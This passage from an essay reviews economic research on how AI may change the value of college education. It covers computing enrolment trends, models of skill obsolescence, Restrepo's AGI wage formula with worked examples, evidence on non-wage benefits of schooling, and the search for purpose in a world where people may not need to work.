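The model is more useful as a guide to direction. If the 12.4 percent fall in computing enrolment lasted for a generation, the workforce would eventually be about 12 percent smaller and, by Palazzo's formula, pay would be about 5 percent higher than otherwise, enough to offset only a small fall in demand. Preston Cooper of the American Enterprise Institute, interviewed by The Practice, thinks the number of computing students had been inflated and points out that official forecasts still show growth in software jobs. David Deming, an economist and now dean of Harvard College, described the drop at Harvard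 as a decline "from a very high base" and said he would be happy for his own child to study computing.

### Skills that AI both teaches and replaces

Students can change their major, but colleges decide what to teach within it. *Training for Obsolescence* (Peterson, 2025) argues that AI will encourage colleges to teach the wrong skills. The skills that AI makes easiest to teach, such as routine programming, may also be the ones it replaces at work. A college that sees its students learning these skills faster will spend more time teaching them, while employers are starting to pay less for them.

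The model compares two planners who divide students' time between skill A, such as routine coding, and skill B, such as negotiation. The naive planner values both skills at today's wages, while the informed planner knows how AI will change them. They agree at the start, but as AI improves, the naive planner gives more time to A and the informed planner gives less. Peterson proves that the gap between them keeps growing.

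Suppose students divide 10 hours a week between two skills, A and B, that pay equally well, and the amount they learn grows with the square root of the time spent. Both planners give each skill 5 hours. Then AI makes an hour of teaching in A 20 percent more productive and cuts the wage for A by 40 percent. The naive planner, who considers only the change in teaching, gives A 5.9 hours. The informed planner, who also considers the wage cut, gives it 3.4. The naive planner's students end up with skills worth 3 percent less than the informed planner's students. If the wage for A falls by 80 percent instead, the loss is 20 percent.

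The conclusion depends on the wage falling by more than teaching improves. In the example, if AI cut the wage for A by less than about 17 percent, even an informed planner would spend more time on A than before, because students would learn much more of it. Peterson assumes the fall in wages is the stronger effect but does not measure it.

There is some evidence that AI tends to be more helpful for teaching the skills it can more easily replace at work. Peterson asked 20 educators to rate how much AI would help teach various skills, and used language models to rank how easily AI could replace each skill at work. The two rankings had a moderate positive correlation (0.38) across 90 skills. Both tended to be higher for skills with a set procedure and a checkable answer. The educators thought AI would be much less useful for teaching skills like perseverance. But the study surveyed only 20 educators,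 and the replaceability ranking reflects what language models expect, so the result is closer to an opinion poll than to a measurement of wages.

Peterson's planner also has more control than a real university, because American students choose their subjects. The move away from computing suggests that many of them already expect lower wages, and they may even be overreacting. Economists have long described such overreactions with "cobweb" models, in which students crowd into a field when pay is high, graduate into a glut, and then stay away until there is a shortage. Nobody knows what computing will pay in 2030, when students who avoid it in 2026 would have graduated.

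The model's account of what happens inside a course is more persuasive. In one extension, AI lowers the value of intermediate skill most, so a student gains from learning basic programming or reaching advanced expertise but loses by stopping in between. In another, easier learning gives students less practice in persistence, which exams do not measure. If both are right, the worst design for a computing degree would be to use AI to bring everyone quickly to a middling standard. A degree that used the time saved to take students further would cost more to teach but might hold its value longer.

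## The case where machines can do every task

Wages, grades and job advertisements show what happens while machines do part of a graduate's work. A student who enters college in 2026 may still be working in 2070, when machines may be able to do all of a graduate's work. *We Won’t be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) works out what people would earn then. Restrepo, a Yale economist who sits on an advisory council at Anthropic, assumes that artificial general intelligence (AGI) can do any job if it has enough computing power, and that the supply of computing power grows without limit. These jobs include physical work, because computers can control machines.

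### Work priced in computing power

Restrepo divides work into two kinds. The economy cannot keep growing without bottleneck work, such as producing energy and food, keeping order and doing science. Supplementary work can stay at its present level while everything else expands. Restrepo tentatively lists crafts, hospitality, customer support, the courts and academic economics as supplementary.

Suppose people alone produced food while machines did everything else. As computing power grew, food would become scarce relative to other goods, and its price would rise until firms found it worthwhile to automate food production. The same holds for all bottleneck work, so machines eventually do some of every kind, though people may work alongside them.

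At that point computing power determines the wage. Suppose a machine needs α units of computing power to do what a worker does in an hour, and one more unit adds A to the economy's output. Each hour the person works frees α units for other uses, where they produce A × α. No employer will pay more than that, because the machine would be cheaper, and competition between employers keeps pay from falling below it:

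Hourly wage = A × α

A worker who can do several tasks chooses the one that would take a machine the most computing power. Some supplementary work stays with people, but only because it pays less than A × α. If it paid more, firms would automate it.

In the long run A and α stop changing, so wages stop growing, while output keeps rising with computing power. Suppose it would take 100 units of computing power to reproduce everything people do. Workers then receive half of all income if machines supply another 100 units, 10 percent if they supply 900, and 1 percent if they supply 9,900. The amount workers receive is the same in each case.

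Workers as a group still earn at least as much as they did before AGI. Restrepo reasons that any group of workers could set up a zone without AGI and produce what they used to, so a competitive economy must pay them at least that much to work elsewhere. The argument fails if land or minerals are also scarce, because the zone would have to compete with the AGI economy for them. The argument also applies only to total wages, so some people's pay can fall a long way.

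### A plumber and an analyst

Restrepo does not discuss education, but the wage formula has a clear implication for it. If α_C is the computing power needed to reproduce an hour of a college graduate's work, and α_H the same for a high-school graduate, then A cancels out and:

College wage premium = ln(α_C / α_H)

It can be inferred from the model that a degree pays only if graduates' work takes more computing power to reproduce than other people's, regardless of how many years they spent learning it. A diploma that reveals talent would be worth only the extra computing power that the talent saves. Both inferences hold only roughly for supplementary work, where pay is below A × α.

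The table uses invented costs, with computing power at $0.50 a unit.

| Worker | Units to reproduce an hour of work | Hourly wage before AGI | Hourly wage with AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plumber | 120 | $30 | $60 |
| Analyst with a degree | 10 for analysis, 40 for waiting tables | $45 | $20 |
| Waiter | 40 | $20 | $20 |

The analyst could earn only $5 an hour from analysis, so waits tables. The analyst's wage premium over the waiter falls from 81 log points to zero, and the plumber earns three times as much as the analyst. Yet the average wage of the three rises slightly, from $31.67 to $33.33, as Restrepo's result implies. If an hour of analysis took 160 units instead of 10, the analyst would earn $80 an hour and the degree would pay better than before.

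Some evidence suggests that machines can reproduce educated work more cheaply than other work. In the tests of AI research described earlier, a model's attempt cost about 3 percent as much as an expert's. The economist Marinescu, in *Comments on Betsey Stevenson’s article*, expects that machines will not be able to do in-person physical jobs cheaply in the medium run, and that workers will move from intellectual jobs to physical ones. Lichtenberg (2026), in *A Yale economist says AGI won’t automate most jobs*, reports that construction workers on data centres earn about 32 percent more than those on other sites, though a building boom would be enough to explain that. Some physical work also requires long training. Surgeons, who need both manual skill and judgment, might be among the most expensive workers to reproduce.

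Wages may not move smoothly towards this limit. If computing power is scarce, firms automate gradually and total wages rise throughout. If computing power is plentiful and firms are waiting for better algorithms, pay for a skill drops suddenly when machines can do its last task, much as in Autor and Thompson's model. Until then, people with that skill may earn a large premium because nobody else can do the work.

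### Doubts about the limit

Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, praise Restrepo's model but are much less sure that workers will gain. The model compares full automation with no automation, but today's workers already use partly automated tools. Moving from partial to full automation could lower their pay, even if they still earn more than they would with no automation. Owners of AI might also gain enough political power that workers no longer receive what their labour is worth.

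Thompson and colleagues also doubt that computing power can replace an athlete, because spectators pay to watch human struggle. Restrepo answers a similar point about therapists by arguing that enough computing power can make up for the missing human touch, and that few parents would refuse a sick child a better diagnosis because a machine made it. This argument is convincing for diagnosis but not for sport, where people are paying for the human effort. Thompson and colleagues add that people spend more of their income on health care, entertainment and education as they get richer. Such spending could support some jobs that require long training, but only where customers insist on a person.

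The limit may also be far away. Thompson and colleagues cite a 2024 study which estimated that, for tasks computer vision could already do, people would remain cheaper for decades even if the cost of automating fell by half every year. The study covered only vision systems, and general models may spread faster. But if the estimate is roughly right, someone who qualifies in the 2030s could have most of a career before Restrepo's wage formula applies.

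### Skills that come from first-hand experience

Wong (2026), an economist at the University of Hong Kong, argues in *The Skill Content of AI* that AI cannot do every kind of work, however much computing power it has. Wong separates ordinary cognitive skill, which AI can learn from text, from first-hand skill, which people acquire by living through situations. For example, a teacher notices the moment a pupil gives up, and a written record may describe that moment but does not contain what the teacher sensed. Wong therefore sets AI's first-hand skill at zero for any amount of computing power.

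In some tasks, cognitive skill can make up for a lack of first-hand skill. A call-centre agent who has the right answer, for example, needs little empathy. Other tasks, such as telling a patient about a cancer diagnosis, need both, and in Wong's model AI cannot do them at any price. As machines make everything else cheaper, people spend a growing share of their income on the tasks that only humans can do, and the price of first-hand skill rises because only a limited number of people have it.

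In Wong's main simulation, half of all tasks permanently stay human. The price of first-hand skill rises to about 4.5 times its level before AI. The price of cognitive skill dips to 0.94 times its old level, then climbs to about 3.3 times that level, because the remaining human tasks need it too. If only a quarter of tasks stay human, the price of first-hand skill rises about fifteenfold, so these figures are illustrations more than forecasts. If the tasks that stay human depend mostly on cognitive skill, its price relative to first-hand skill ends up 36 percent higher than before AI, instead of 28 percent lower.

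The difference is modest for a college degree. Suppose a college graduate and a high-school graduate have equal first-hand skill, the college graduate has three times as much cognitive skill, and the two skills start at the same price. The college graduate's wage premium is then 69 log points before AI, 61 in Wong's main case and 77 in the reversed one. Wong draws a conclusion about the kind of education rather than its length, favouring projects, apprenticeships and mentoring over lectures. Wong also warns that AI is taking the junior jobs in which professionals used to gain experience.

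The protection holds only if AI has no first-hand skill at all. Employers in the model choose whoever produces more per dollar, so if AI had even a little of this skill, they would use it for every task once computing power became cheap enough. Systems that learn from video, sensors and their own conversations with people could plausibly acquire a little. In Restrepo's terms, Wong assumes that α is infinite for half of all tasks, and nobody has shown that it is.

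### Schooling without the pay

If the pay premium disappeared, people might still want education for its other benefits. Oreopoulos and Salvanes, in *How large are returns to schooling?*, argue that these are worth at least as much as the extra pay. They link schooling to better decisions about health and parenting, more trust in other people, more patience and more enjoyable work, and add that some students enjoy studying. Part of their evidence compares people with different amounts of schooling, with and without holding family income constant. Holding income constant makes sense for a world in which schooling no longer raises it, but selection could still explain some of the differences, since people who study longer may have been healthier and more patient to begin with.

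The link between education and enjoyable work looks weak even before that correction. *Job Satisfaction, Education, and the Hedonic Treadmill*, a post on Caplan's blog, reports that high-school dropouts are only 7 percentage points less likely than college graduates to be satisfied with their jobs. In *Human Capital, Signaling, and Ability Bias for X*, a guest post on the same blog, Naik guesses that most of the links between education and non-wage outcomes reflect ability, and that education causes very little of them.

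For health, rises in the school-leaving age offer a better test.

| Reform | Extra schooling required | Effect on income | Effect on health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 1972 | From age 15 to 16 | Higher | Fewer dementia diagnoses by age 65 |
| West Germany, 1946–69 | From eight years to nine | Disputed | No clear effect at ages 30 to 74 |
| Sweden, 1936–53 | From six years to seven | Little or none | No clear effect on dementia |

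*Education reduces dementia incidence and mitigates genetic risk* (Barcellos, Carvalho and colleagues, 2026) compared about 107,000 volunteers born just before and just after 1 September 1957, the cutoff for a British reform that made people 14 percentage points more likely to stay in school until 16. The reform cut the share with a dementia diagnosis by 0.2 points, from 0.49 percent. These figures imply that a full year of school would prevent more cases than there were, so Barcellos and colleagues trust the direction of the estimate but not its size. The reform also made people 2.3 points more likely to have a household income of at least £31,000.

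Hollenbach, Schmitz and Tawiah (2026), in *Life-cycle health effects of compulsory schooling*, found that each year of schooling was associated with a roughly 8 percent lower chance of a hospital stay, but the year added by the German reform had no detectable effect on hospital stays, diagnoses or weight. They also found that more than half of 24 earlier studies using similar methods detected no health effect. Results for mortality conflict even within Britain. *The causal effects of education on adult health, mortality and income* uses the higher school-leaving age to estimate that a year of school cut mortality by 1.4 percentage points, ten times the simple association. But Hollenbach and colleagues cite a study by Damon Clark and Heather Royer that found no effect on mortality from Britain's 1947 or 1972 reform.

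Lessons alone do not seem to improve health. A review that Hollenbach and colleagues cite concludes that compulsory schooling improves health only if it raises income or gives students different classmates. The Swedish study, which covered 1.3 million people, fits that conclusion. *Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span* suggests that schooling may help partly by putting people ahead of others, which cannot happen when everyone gets the extra year. This could also explain the Swedish result. Three reforms that differ in many ways cannot settle the matter, but they give little reason to expect large health benefits from schooling that no longer raises income. If AGI made everyone rich, people could also have the benefits of income without going to school.

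Evidence on civic life is thinner. The German reform made people more favourable to immigration but did not change their democratic values or political participation, according to studies that Hollenbach and colleagues cite. The reasoning gain from the Norwegian reform is probably the safest benefit, because it appeared at about eighteen, before most careers had begun. People might still lose it later if they had no demanding work.

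### Life after the job

In *What Is There to Fear in a Post AGI World*, the economist Stevenson asks what would give people purpose if they did not need to work. Stevenson finds that income reliably raises life satisfaction, though each further dollar adds less. But in Gallup surveys of 132 countries, people in poor countries were more likely than people in rich ones to feel that their lives had an important purpose, a difference that researchers attribute to religion. In Japan, people's sense of purpose is more closely linked to volunteering and community life than to income.

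The closest precedent Stevenson offers is housework. Washing machines and vacuum cleaners removed much of the labour, but people at first raised their standards of cleanliness, and American mothers still spent 32 hours a week on housework in 1965. Many felt the work had lost its point. They found new purposes in education, civic life and paid jobs, but paid jobs might not be available in a world with AGI.

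Stevenson also describes the spread of American high schools in the early twentieth century as a policy to improve well-being as much as wages. As farms needed fewer workers, school gave teenagers a protected adolescence and a new route to status. College might do the same for adults whom AGI leaves without work, though families were easier to persuade about high school because it also prepared people for better-paid jobs. Marinescu warns that a world without work could leave people worse off if they had no incentive like a wage to do what they find meaningful. Courses could provide some of that incentive through deadlines and classmates.

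### Whether it has to take twenty years

None of this evidence supports twenty years of study in particular. The reforms added a seventh, ninth or eleventh year of school, so their results don't show the effects of a doctorate. People can find purpose and company in a choir or an evening class as well as in a degree.

The economic reasons to study early in life would also weaken. A year of study at 20 can raise pay for 45 years, while the same year at 60 raises it for perhaps five, so people who study to earn more do it young. People who study for pleasure or company can spread their courses over a lifetime. Children would still need to learn to read and reason early, because later learning depends on these skills.

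Long study would become cheaper relative to income. If wages were only a tenth of people's income and the rest came from shares in computing power or public payments, a student who gave up a year's wages would lose a tenth of a year's income. Someone who wanted to spend twenty years learning mathematics could afford it more easily than today's students can, provided the income from computing power reached people who own none of it.
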